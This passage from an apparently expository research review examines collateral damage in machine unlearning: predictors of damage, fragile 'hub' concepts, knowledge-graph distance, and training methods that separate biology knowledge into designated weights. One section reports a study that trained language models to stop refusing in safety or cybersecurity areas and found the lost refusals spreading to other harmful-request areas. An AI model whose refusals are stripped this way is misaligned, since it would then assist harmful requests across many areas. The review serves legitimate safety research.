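Su and colleagues also tested whether a developer could predict the damage from the data alone. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, they predict the ratio

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})},$$

where PPL is perplexity. If unlearning quadruples perplexity on the forget set and doubles it on the evaluation set, $\rho$ is 0.5. A value near 0 means the damage stayed within the forget set, and a value above 1 means the evaluation set suffered more than the target.

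The predictors use 80 features. Some describe a single set, for example by the length of its passages or how similar they are to each other. Others compare the two sets, for example by the distance between their centroids (the averages of their passage embeddings). The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the predictions account for, for the best of three types of predictor in each case. The first column of results comes from leaving out one domain of forget sets at a time, and the second from testing on a tenth domain that was never used in training.

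| Model | Method | One domain left out at a time | Held-out tenth domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama | NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Llama | UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen | Gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen | NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen | UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 |

These high figures are somewhat optimistic because the best predictor was chosen after the results were known. For Qwen with gradient ascent, $R^2$ on the tenth domain ranged from 0.26 to 0.75 depending on the type of predictor, and a developer would have to choose the type in advance.

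High accuracy also doesn't show that similarity is responsible. The tests in the first column hold out forget sets but reuse the same evaluation sets across runs. A predictor can therefore learn from other runs which kinds of evaluation set show the most damage, and recognise them by features such as passage length. Jin and Ren's additive predictor worked in a similar way.

Su and colleagues find that features comparing the two sets matter most, especially the distance between their centroids. The regression predicts less damage as this distance grows. The smaller coefficients are hard to interpret because many of the features overlap. For instance, greater variation in the length of the forget passages raises the predicted damage when length is measured in characters but lowers it when length is measured in words.

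A predictor that uses only the centroids is a better test of similarity. Su and colleagues ran it on Llama and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and observed damage.

| Method | Centroids only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

By this measure, similarity between the sets gives a useful but rough ranking, and for UNDIAL the other features add nothing. However, the right-hand column conflicts with the rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 that Su and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper for UNDIAL in both models. An $R^2$ of 0.85 also requires an ordinary correlation of at least 0.92, which would be surprising alongside a rank correlation of 0.59. The centroid figures are provisional until someone resolves this conflict.

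Damage also varied between forget sets under the same method and settings, which is the main reason to try to predict it. Su and colleagues report that, for Llama with gradient ascent, the most damaging forget set did 2.15 times as much damage as the least damaging one. That figure may be a mistake, because they also give 2.15 as the ratio between damage to the forget set and damage to other clusters, where it matches the averages (5.20 divided by 2.42).

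### Distance in text, in the model and in a graph

Rinberg et al. and Su et al. measure distance with outside text encoders. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* instead compares images by their activations in the classifier's own penultimate layer. These activations are the inputs to the final linear layer, so their similarity is one of the two factors in the first-order coupling through that layer. This makes it less surprising that the similarity predicts damage, and makes the result weaker evidence about human categories. For example, two digits can be close in this layer because they have similar shapes, regardless of what the numbers mean.

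Internal similarity does not always give good predictions either, as Jin and Ren found with OLMo-1B. They compared whole passages from a general text collection, whereas the couch experiment looked at one narrow group of images and a layer that directly determines the class.

The link between similarity and damage can also change when the method uses retain data. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* analyses a linear classifier trained with random labels on the forget set and correct labels on the whole retain set. The random labels push the classifier's logits (its outputs before conversion to probabilities) towards zero on forgotten examples. In the limit, the unlearned classifier agrees with the retrained one on every retained training example but can still differ on new examples.

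In an invented case, the retained example has input (1, 0) and a logit of 2, so the smallest weight vector that fits it is (2, 0). The forgotten example has input (0.6, 0.8), and the retrained classifier gives it a logit of 1.2. Keeping the first logit at 2 while reducing the second to 0 requires the weights (2, −1.5).

| New example | Cosine with the forgotten example | Retrained logit | Unlearned logit |
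|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Both logits change by 0.9, even though one example points in almost the same direction as the forgotten one and the other is orthogonal to it. The change is harmful in the first case if the correct label is positive, and in the second if it is negative. Neither change is visible in the retain-set results, which are perfect. Deviations in the experiments were still larger near the deleted images, so the trend held in practice, but cosine similarity predicts damage less reliably in this setting than it does for gradient ascent on a single example.

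As a remedy, the researchers replace the random labels with the predictions of a small classifier trained on the 1,000 retained images closest to the forget set. With this method, accuracy on retained couches was 97.4%, close to the retrained model's 99.7%. Training the small classifier on 1,000 random images instead gave almost the same accuracy on retained couches (97.6%), but lower accuracy on couches in the test set (37.6%, compared with 43.0% using the closest images). A random set of 1,000 images would contain only about five couches, so the advantage of the closest images may come mainly from including enough couches, rather than from similarity in general.

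*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) uses another kind of distance, the number of links between entities in a knowledge graph. Each link represents a fact, such as the one from Einstein to the Nobel Prize, and the study tests whether unlearning one link harms others. Each retained fact has the same subject as the forgotten fact but must involve a different kind of relation, and its answer must be more than three links away from the forgotten answer. For example, a model that should forget Einstein's Nobel Prize might have to retain his birth in Germany. Most people would consider these facts closely related, although the graph rule treats them as separate.

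The results on these retained facts depend heavily on the method. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, word overlap with the correct answers was 0.728 before unlearning. It fell to 0.514 and 0.591 after two knowledge-editing methods, AlphaEdit and WISE, but rose to 0.938 after NPO. Unlearning probably didn't teach the model these facts, so part of the rise may reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers. The scores are therefore an imperfect measure of damage at a distance.

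Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that a fact can be distant in the graph but close in the model's representation, and that unlearning could corrupt it. They explain why with a lower bound on how far representations move. Let $z_i$ be the representation of the target and $z_j$ that of another fact, and let $\Delta\theta$ be the change in the parameters. If $L$ limits how quickly the effect of a parameter change can vary between nearby representations, then to first order

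$$\|\Delta z_j\|\;\ge\;\|\Delta z_i\|-L\,\|z_i-z_j\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|.$$

Suppose the target moves by 2 and $L\|\Delta\theta\|$ is 0.5. A fact at distance 1 must then move by at least 1.5. At distance 4 or more, the bound falls to zero, so the fact could stay where it is or move a long way. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect change near the target, but no reason to expect distant facts to be safe. The image experiments on ESD and STEREO showed that movement in a representation is not the same as damage.

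### What averages reveal about individual topics

Averaging can turn a very weak correlation into a strong one. Su and colleagues predicted damage to groups of passages, while Jin and Ren compared individual passages. Suppose distance has a correlation of only 0.10 with damage to individual passages, so that it accounts for 1% of the variation. If researchers average the damage over sets of 50 passages at the same distance, and the other 99% of the variation is independent between passages, that 99% shrinks to about 2%. Distance then accounts for about a third of the variation between the set averages, and the correlation rises to 0.58.

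This is close to the highest correlation that Su and colleagues found with centroids alone. Distance could therefore rank groups of passages fairly well and still be nearly useless for finding the particular passages that unlearning will damage. Their passage-level correlation isn't necessarily 0.10, however, because passages in a cluster may share other sources of damage.

The RippleBench curves average over even more topics, roughly 540 at each position, with about 2,700 questions in total per position. If 1% of the topics at one position lost 40 points each, the curve would fall by only 0.4 points at that position.

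Each topic has only five questions, so the topic scores of a single unlearned model wouldn't reliably show which topics are fragile. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on five questions has a standard error of about 20 points, and many topics would seem to gain or lose a great deal by chance. It would help to ask more questions per topic and to compare the eight methods, since a topic that lost correct answers under most of them is more likely to be fragile than one that lost them in a single run.

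## Hubs: concepts coupled to many others

Hubs show up only in a damage matrix, not in averages over distance. One such matrix, for an image generator, has two clear receiving hubs, both concepts the model drew poorly before any unlearning. The evidence for emitting hubs is more mixed, and much of it comes from studies that didn't measure damage to retained concepts.

### Two fragile concepts among 25

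In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) chose 25 classes from the ImageNet image collection in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They removed concepts from Stable Diffusion one at a time, generated 500 images of each class, and counted how often the correct class was among a classifier's top five predictions.

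Most of the damage stayed within the human-defined groups. Removing the English springer harmed the other four dog breeds and little else. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small roof structure that holds bells), which lost accuracy whichever concept the researchers removed, including Taylor Swift, Van Gogh, guns and nudity. Both were still fragile when the researchers varied the concept that replaced the target.

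Before unlearning, the classifier recognised only about 60% of the model's images of oboes and bell cotes, compared with nearly 100% for the other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were the bell cote and the projector, which that model also generated poorly from the start. Whether a concept is a hub therefore seems to depend on how well the particular model has learned it.

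A weakly learned concept can look like a hub even if unlearning affects all concepts equally. Suppose the recognition scores for each concept's images have a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier recognises an image if its score is above zero. A concept recognised 60% of the time has an average score of 0.25, and one recognised 98% of the time has an average of 2.05. If unlearning lowers every score by 0.5, recognition of the first concept falls by 20 percentage points and recognition of the second by only 4.

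Unequal starting accuracy could also help explain why the matrix is asymmetric. Bui and colleagues found that removing concept A could affect concept B more than removing B affected A. The first-order estimate can't produce this difference by itself, because the gradient inner product is the same in both directions.

Someone choosing retain data needs to protect the bell cote whether it is strongly coupled to other concepts or merely close to the threshold. A list of the target's neighbours would usually leave it out.

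### Claims that change whatever else is updated

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) built a much larger matrix, using small models of about 100 million parameters that judge whether factual claims are true. The researchers reversed the model's answer to one claim at a time and recorded which other answers changed. In the resulting graph, an arrow runs from each updated claim to every other claim whose answer changed with it.

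The table covers two datasets, FEVER and LeapOfThought. The averages and the share of possible arrows follow from the published totals.

| | FEVER | LeapOfThought |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,444 | 8,642 |
| Share of possible arrows present | 1.7% | 13% |
| Average arrows in (and out) per claim | 180 | 1,124 |
| Arrows in, 95th percentile | 1,088 | 5,347 |
| Arrows out, 95th percentile | 390 | 3,087 |

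Both kinds of hub appear here. In LeapOfThought, the most fragile 5% of claims changed in at least 62% of the runs. If the arrows in FEVER were placed at random, the 95th percentile would be about 200 in each direction, far below the actual figures. In both datasets, the incoming figure is also much higher than the outgoing one, so fragility is more concentrated than the power to disrupt.

The researchers looked for reasons why particular claims were connected and found none, describing the links as "essentially random". But on FEVER, when updating A changes B and updating B changes C, updating A also changes C 67% of the time, compared with 1.7% if the links were random.

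One possible explanation is that each update, which pushes an answer from true to false or from false to true, also makes the model slightly more likely to give the new answer in general. Claims on which the model was undecided would then flip together, whatever their subject. Consistent with this, initially wrong answers changed more often than correct ones (about 4% versus 2.5% on FEVER), much as the poorly drawn oboe was easier to damage.

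Closeness still mattered in these models. On a dataset of facts about people, 64% of answers overall survived an update, but only 48% of answers to other questions about the same person did. The updates changed answers instead of removing knowledge, and the models are very small by current standards, so the graph is weak evidence of how many hubs a large model would have.

### Popular entities as emitting hubs

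Unlearning a target might damage many other concepts because the model has learned many facts about it. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, tested this with invented knowledge, which let them control how many facts each entity had. They generated two graphs of 200 entities, in which each link is a fact. One was a random graph, where entities have similar numbers of links, and the other was a scale-free graph, where a few entities have many links and most have few.

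They trained small language models from scratch on each graph, then used an editing method called ROME to delete one fact at a time by redirecting it to a special "deleted" entity. They measured damage as the fall in accuracy over all the facts in the graph, and correlated it with the number of links of the entity whose fact they deleted.

| Graph | Layers | Correlation | Mean damage (points) | Largest damage (points) |
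|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Random | 12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Random | 24 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Scale-free | 6 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Scale-free | 12 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Scale-free | 24 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

Average damage was about the same in both graphs, but the worst deletion did about 12 times the average damage in the scale-free graph and three or four times the average in the random graph. The number of links varies little between entities in the random graph, so the weak correlations there don't show that links are unimportant.

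The paper's title calls the side effects catastrophic, but no deletion lowered accuracy by more than 1.13 percentage points. The accuracy figure also includes the entity's own remaining facts. If deleting one fact about a person corrupts half of the others about that person, damage will rise with the number of facts even if nobody else is affected. Editing a popular entity would then do more damage even if the entity were not coupled to many others, which is what matters for choosing a retain set. Excluding the entity's own facts from the score would show whether the damage reaches other entities.

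Generated images of real people give conflicting evidence about whether fame increases collateral damage. *I-CARE* found that unlearning damaged images of famous people more, by one measure of image structure. But in a separate test of how strongly the image generator associated occupations with levels of fame, unlearning weakened the associations more for less famous people. Because the two results use different measures, a person's fame is not a safe guide to whether they need protection.

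### Connected facts within the forget set

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) also studies connectedness, but it examines which targeted facts survive unlearning. Its framework, SKEB, represents each subject as a graph built from text. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities, such as characters and places, and 35,922 links between entities that occur in the same chapter. The graph for US senators in office between 2000 and 2010 has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links between entities mentioned together in Wikipedia articles.

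The senators' graph is only slightly denser than the first graph. It has 4.5% of all possible links, compared with 4.3%, and its average entity has about 69 links, compared with about 55.

Entanglement here means a score for a prompt, based on the entities it names. Shah and colleagues define nine scores. Some count or weight the links between the named entities. Others measure how tightly those entities form a cluster, for example by density (the share of possible links between them that exist) or by the average number of steps from one to another. The analysis rests mainly on the ninth, the distance-weighted influence score:

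$$\mathrm{DWIS}(x,R)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n,R)}$$

$N_x$ is the set of entities named in prompt $x$, and $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is the number of times the prompt names entity $n$. $R$ is a set of central entities, such as the main characters, and $\mathrm{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links between $n$ and the nearest entity in $R$. A prompt that names one main character and one character one link away scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85.

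Each step reduces a mention's weight by only 15%, so a mention two steps from the centre still contributes 0.72, and the score is close to a count of names. Each mention can contribute at most 1, yet one reported prompt scores 71.2, which would require at least 72 mentions. The reported scores may therefore include a scaling that the formula omits.

### The change of sign after gradient ascent

The experiment used 300 questions and statements per subject, each in four versions: the original, an emotional appeal, a logical argument and an appeal to authority. Four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters responded to them before and after unlearning. One unlearning method, WHP (from "Who's Harry Potter"), overrides the knowledge by training the model to continue the forget texts generically. The other is gradient ascent on the forget set with a KL penalty on the retain set. Other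 language models judged how factual each response was.

| Model state | Correlation between score and factual recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with KL | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The last correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, but it was weak. Even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

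Shah and colleagues explain the reversal by shared parameters. If a well-connected fact relies on the same parameters as many other targeted facts, then every step against one of those facts also weakens it. The first-order estimate makes the argument precise. When gradient ascent runs on a whole forget set $F$, the loss on fact $j$ rises by approximately

$$\eta\sum_{i\in F} g_i\cdot g_j.$$

Suppose a forget set has 100 facts, and each fact's gradient has length 1. One fact's gradient has an inner product of 0.3 with the gradients of 50 other facts, while a second fact's gradient has no overlap with any other. The first fact's loss rises 1 + 50 × 0.3 = 16 times as fast as the second's, so the first fact is forgotten much sooner.

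This mechanism is plausible, but it should also apply to WHP, which trains on the forget texts by gradient steps too. A regression in the paper suggests that it does. The coefficient linking the score to recall was 0.89 before unlearning, 0.27 after WHP and −0.57 after gradient ascent, so prompts with high scores lost much of their advantage under both methods. Connected facts had a large recall advantage before unlearning and kept some of it after WHP, which is a more accurate description than Shah and colleagues' claim that connectedness is a barrier to forgetting under WHP.

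Stronger forgetting can't fully explain the reversal either. On Harry Potter, average recall was similar after the two methods (14.8% and 13.1%), yet the correlations had opposite signs.

### A test of the causal claim

To show that connectedness causes the difference, the researchers rewrote prompts to change their scores and checked that an embedding model still rated each rewrite as similar in meaning to the original. For each subject, they raised the scores of 100 low-scoring prompts and lowered the scores of 100 high-scoring prompts. The table shows factual recall before and after the rewriting.

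| Prompts | WHP | Gradient ascent with KL |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, then raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| High score, then lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes go in the predicted direction, but the starting values in the last column conflict with the prediction. High-scoring prompts should do worse than low-scoring ones after gradient ascent, but before rewriting they did almost three times as well (0.37 versus 0.13). The appeals to authority also conflict with the prediction. They had the highest average score of the four versions, yet after gradient ascent, recall was 5 to 17 points higher with them than with the original prompts in all eight combinations.

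Besides changing connectedness, the rewriting added or removed facts that the model was supposed to recall. One original sentence said that Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during a battle, and the new version named the spell, two of the friends, the place and the battle. Another sentence, which named four students, Lord Voldemort and the Room of Requirement, became one about "several students" in a hidden room.

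Extra clues should help under both methods, so they can't explain why the same kind of edit had opposite effects, but the prompts' resemblance to the forget texts might. Gradient ascent trains the model not to produce passages full of these names, so a prompt full of them could trigger a broken answer, while a vague prompt about senators and a climate bill could get an ordinary, truthful one. Judges following the published instructions would count the vague prompt's answer as factual, because they rate what percentage of a response is objectively verifiable and have no correct answer to compare it with. High-scoring prompts produced more fabrication after gradient ascent, which fits this explanation as well as it fits shared parameters.

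The experiment therefore shows that wording strongly affects an unlearned model's output, and that the effect depends on the method. It doesn't isolate connectedness as the cause. Comparing prompts that contain central names with prompts that contain the same number of peripheral names would come closer to doing that.

The evidence about collateral damage is even more indirect. The graphs record which names appear together in text, and entities with many links are also mentioned often, so the score may reflect how thoroughly the model learned a fact. The study does not measure gradients or shared weights. All its recall figures are for facts the model was meant to forget, and its only check on other knowledge is a general benchmark, on which the models kept 93% to 95% of their original performance. The same sum of inner products would apply to a retained fact coupled to many targeted ones,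 making it a receiving hub, but the study does not test any such facts.

Shah and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which prompts would still yield facts. Its AUC was up to 0.83 on new prompts about the same subjects. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a prompt with a factual answer above one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A simpler version trained on one subject and tested on the other had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.65.

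### The safety concept

Behaviours, like facts, can be emitting hubs. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) trained two language models to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or safety, and then measured refusals in seven areas, including bias, privacy and toxicity. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow subject of the training.

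Unlearning refusals on safety reduced refusals in nearly all the other areas, while unlearning them on cybersecurity mainly affected safety. Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar pattern inside one of the models before unlearning. In an early layer, the main direction of the safety activations overlapped broadly with the activations for all the other areas, while the main direction for cybersecurity was closest to safety.

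The forget sets consisted of refusals, which tend to have similar wording whatever the request. This makes some spread likely for both safety and cybersecurity, so it can't explain why safety had the wider effect. The breadth of the safety category might explain the difference. Its prompts came from several general collections of harmful requests, and a person could well have guessed that "safety" would overlap with more areas than "cybersecurity". In one of the two models, the researchers also had to train all the parameters for safety, whereas a small set of added weights was enough for cybersecurity.

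The study tested only two targets, so it can show that one spread further than the other, but not that safety is unusual among concepts in general. Still, overlap in activations correctly predicted the wider spread in this case, and the likely hub is a broad human category.

### Looking for hubs in the parameters

No published study seems to have identified hubs from gradients or curvature and compared them with human categories. The closest work is Bui and colleagues' pairwise unlearning matrix, which has human-defined groups and two concepts that break the pattern, but its 25 concepts are too few to show what kinds of concept become hubs.

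The loss kernel that Adam and colleagues computed could support a larger search for hubs, since it covers 10,000 images that each have a place in the WordNet hierarchy. The search would look for images strongly coupled to others in many unrelated categories. Computing the kernel took three hours on four data-centre GPUs and required no unlearning runs.

Adding up each image's covariances would not work well, because the method favours weight changes that keep the total loss low. If the total loss never changed, an image's positive and negative covariances across the whole training set would cancel exactly. Counting the strong positive links avoids this problem. The kernel is also symmetric, so it can't be used to distinguish concepts that cause damage from those that receive it.

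Whether to normalise also matters. Adam and colleagues mostly use correlations, which remove differences in how much each image's loss varies. This helps find images that the network processes similarly, but it could hide a concept like the bell cote, which may stand out only because small changes affect it so much. Unnormalised covariances keep that information but mix general fragility with coupling between particular pairs.

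## Controlled tests: changing how much structure concepts share

Most of the evidence so far is correlational, because researchers compared damage with the similarity or overlap they found in existing models. Two experiments from 2026 tested interventions instead. One changed how much structure a model's knowledge of biology shares with the rest of its knowledge, and the other changed which concepts a model learns together.

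### Why correlations are not enough

Suppose a model has seen only a few texts about ten obscure instruments. Its activations for all ten might be similar, and it might have learned facts about them so weakly that almost any change to the parameters causes errors. Overlap would then correlate with damage, but only because too little training caused both. Separating the activations without more training would not protect the facts.

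The same problem applies to TOFU, where Maini and colleagues took the order in which scores fell as a sign of "knowledge entanglement". Shah and colleagues found correlations between connectedness and recall, but these changed sign between unlearning methods, so a correlation under one method does not establish a general effect.

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, came closer to an experiment. They ranked an image classifier's training images by how far their embeddings were from the average embedding, then took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking to get three levels of entanglement between the forget set and the remaining images. All the unlearning methods matched a retrained model less well when entanglement was high, and methods that relabel the forgotten images did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues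 suggest that training an image towards a wrong label pulls nearby retained images towards that label too.

But the three forget sets contained different images, so they may have differed in more than entanglement. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues found that most methods also perform worse on images that the model has memorised, meaning images it classifies correctly only because they were in its training data. To isolate entanglement, researchers need to keep the data the same and change the model.

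Earlier studies directly tested a similar intuition, that an edit should work best on the parameters where a fact is stored. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hase and colleagues (2023) and Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) found that success did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation techniques pick out.

### Steering biology into designated weights

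Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and changed only the model. They used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method designed to confine a subject to weights that a developer can later delete (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, *Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025).

Each layer of the model has 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network with 4,096 hidden units. SGTM designates one head and 64 hidden units per layer for biology. It then treats training texts in three ways.

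| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | All | Designated only |
| A random 10% of other text | All except designated | All except designated |
| The remaining 90% of other text | All | All |

For a biology article, the training program calculates the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero for all weights outside the designated group, so only the designated weights change. These weights can still build on the grammar and vocabulary stored elsewhere, because the prediction uses the whole model. For the random 10% of other text, the program sets the designated weights to zero while the model makes its prediction, which trains the rest of the model to work without them.

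Some articles without the biology label still contain biology, and SGTM does not mask the gradients from those passages. Shilov and colleagues studied this problem in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with some weights designated for Spanish. After training, they calculated gradients without masking and found that Spanish text produced larger gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the designated weights than elsewhere. Once the split exists, unlabelled text therefore tends to update the weights designated for its content more than the others, which researchers call absorption.

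Shilov and colleagues finished by setting the designated weights to zero. Wybitul and colleagues left those weights in place and applied ordinary unlearning methods, without using any information about how the models were trained.

### Six models and three measures of separation

Wybitul and colleagues trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, about 3.7% of which was biology. They used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. Spreading the SGTM steps throughout training would have made it harder to vary the degree of separation across models, because absorption would produce substantial separation even with few such steps.

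To check that the models really differed, they averaged the final layer's activations over each test text and scaled the result to length 1. This gave one cloud of points for biology and another for other subjects. They compared the clouds using three measures. The first is the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_F^2}{\tfrac12\left(\|\mu_R-\mu\|^2+\|\mu_F-\mu\|^2\right)}$$

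Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$ are the averages of the retain and forget clouds, $\mu$ is the overall average, and each $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared distance of a cloud's points from its own average. A lower score means less entanglement. In an invented one-dimensional example, the biology points are 0 and 2 and the other points are 0 and −2. Each cloud has a variance of 1, and the averages are 1 and −1, so the score is 2/1 = 2. If the biology points move to 3 and 5 and the others to −3 and −5, the variances stay the same but the score falls to 2/16 = 0.125.

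The second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of the clouds after a transformation that also captures differences in their shape. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points must move along each line to make one cloud match the other. Like κ in the image studies, all three measures describe activations rather than gradients.

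They all showed biology separating further from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to an evenly spaced scale. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues also compared subjects close to biology (medicine, chemistry and the environment) with more distant ones. The close subjects also separated from the distant ones, but three to four times less than biology did. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused this separation, since articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology.

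### The cost of forgetting in each model

The first of the three unlearning methods, weighted gradient ascent (WGA), is a form of gradient difference that gives more weight to biology tokens the model predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) uses no biology text. It trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values, so knowledge the retain set doesn't maintain tends to disappear. The third method, RMU, disrupts the activations that biology text produces in one layer.

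Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and measured how much the loss rose from each model's starting point. They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table shows how many times greater the collateral damage was in the model without SGTM than in the most disentangled models.

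| Method | Cost ratio, retain set | Result on subjects close to biology |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 | About 4 |
| WDR | About 1.3 | Same order, overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 | No clear order |

The result is clearest for gradient ascent, where the three more disentangled models all had lower retain costs than the three less disentangled ones. If the models' order were random, this would happen one time in 20. The seeds account for variation in unlearning, but each level of SGTM has only one trained model, so chance differences between training runs could affect the results for all three methods.

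The evidence from the other methods is weaker. The WDR results also have overlapping errors on the retain set. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage to the retain set as WDR, and the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the more disentangled group. A fourfold reduction in such slight damage points the same way but would matter little in practice.

The result on subjects close to biology is more useful for predicting collateral damage, because none of the methods trained on those subjects. Under gradient ascent, loss on these subjects also rose about four times as much in the most entangled model. The texts were the same for every model, so no measure of similarity in meaning could have predicted this difference.

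### What else the training changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because a different training procedure may also alter other properties of the model. One such property is how well the model knows biology. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with SGTM throughout and kept the designated weights. Ordinary training could have reached the same biology loss with 85% less compute. Poorly learned biology may be easier to disrupt, as the poorly drawn oboe was in Stable Diffusion. Measuring each model from its own starting loss does not remove this difference. Comparing models that know biology equally well would help.

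SGTM also concentrates biology knowledge in a small group of weights, so the lower collateral damage could come from where the knowledge is stored as well as from how much structure it shares with other knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues distinguish these two factors, but their intervention changes both.

Boglioni and colleagues separated the storage of individual facts more strictly. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented personal profiles divided into six groups. Training on each group updated only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three formed the retain set, so the model learned the two sets by changing different weights.

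This separation did not prevent collateral damage. When forget and retain questions asked for the same type of information, such as an email address, some methods could not remove only the forget set. With AlphaEdit, stronger settings lowered performance on both sets almost equally. Boglioni and colleagues avoided the problem in their main tests by using different types of information for the two sets.

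Separate storage may not be enough because a weight's gradient does not depend on which text last changed that weight. Two questions with the same form can have similar gradients even if the model stored their answers in different places. Consistent with this, the weights that existing methods changed most were hardly more likely than chance to be the ones that stored the forgotten facts. The best of these methods scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect targeting.

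A method that was given the location of the correct weights and changed only those scored 0.915 and had the best overall results on the forget and retain sets. It used a different objective from the other methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having the location.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model in which different articles use partly separate neurons. Each layer has 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, and each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles activates its own random 100 from the pool. Two articles share an average of only about 1.25 pool neurons per layer, however similar their subjects are. Switching off one article's pool neurons removed most facts found only in that article but left facts that also appeared elsewhere largely intact. By contrast, gradient ascent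 and NPO damaged facts in related articles about as fast as the target article's own facts.

This supports the idea that separation limits damage, but the test is less controlled because both the model and the removal method change. When the researchers switch off an article's neurons, they also activate those of the most similar remaining article, which may help the model recall the shared facts.

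### Learning alongside related concepts

In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how related concepts were to each other. They took real concepts and facts about them from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones so that a language model could learn about the renamed concepts only from the training texts. They measured relatedness as the cosine similarity between the concepts' collected facts, using embeddings from a separate text encoder.

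In the first version, GPT-2 Large learned each target concept together with 100 others. It gave the target's correct answers an average probability of 57.5% when the others were the most closely related concepts, and 75.9% when they were the least related. But shared answers could have caused this difference, because the most closely related concepts covered 19.3% of the target's answer strings, compared with 0.3% for the least related.

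The controlled version used 100 targets with 75 companions each. In two of the three conditions, the companions' answers shared no content words with the target's. For example, if the target lived in a "forest", a companion might live in "woodland". All three conditions had the same mix of fact types.

| Companions | Shared answers | Target probability, compared with first row |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly related | None | – |
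| Closely related | None | 11.6 points lower |
| Closely related | Left as they were | 9.4 points lower |

Close companions lowered the probability for 79% of the targets, even without shared answers. Shared answers helped slightly. Because each target appears in every condition, a few fragile targets can't explain the difference. However, companions that all resemble the target probably also resemble one another, which could contribute to the difference by making the whole group harder to learn.

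Yao and colleagues attribute about 60% of the original gap to relatedness by dividing 11.6 points by 18.5 points, but those two numbers come from different designs. In the controlled version, the total gap was 9.4 points, and relatedness accounts for all of it.

They also compared the concepts' circuits, the sets of internal connections that preserve at least 70% of the model's performance on a concept. The circuits of closely related concepts overlapped more consistently. This fits an explanation based on shared structure, but it is a correlation, because the experiment changed the companions and not the circuits.

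The effect on final performance may be smaller in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.1% with the closest 100 companions and 86.7% with the most distant. A clear gap reappeared when Yao and colleagues used only 20 companions, repeated to keep the amount of training the same. The gap was largest midway through training and then narrowed, so they describe the effect at this model size mainly as slower learning. The controlled version used only GPT-2 Large.

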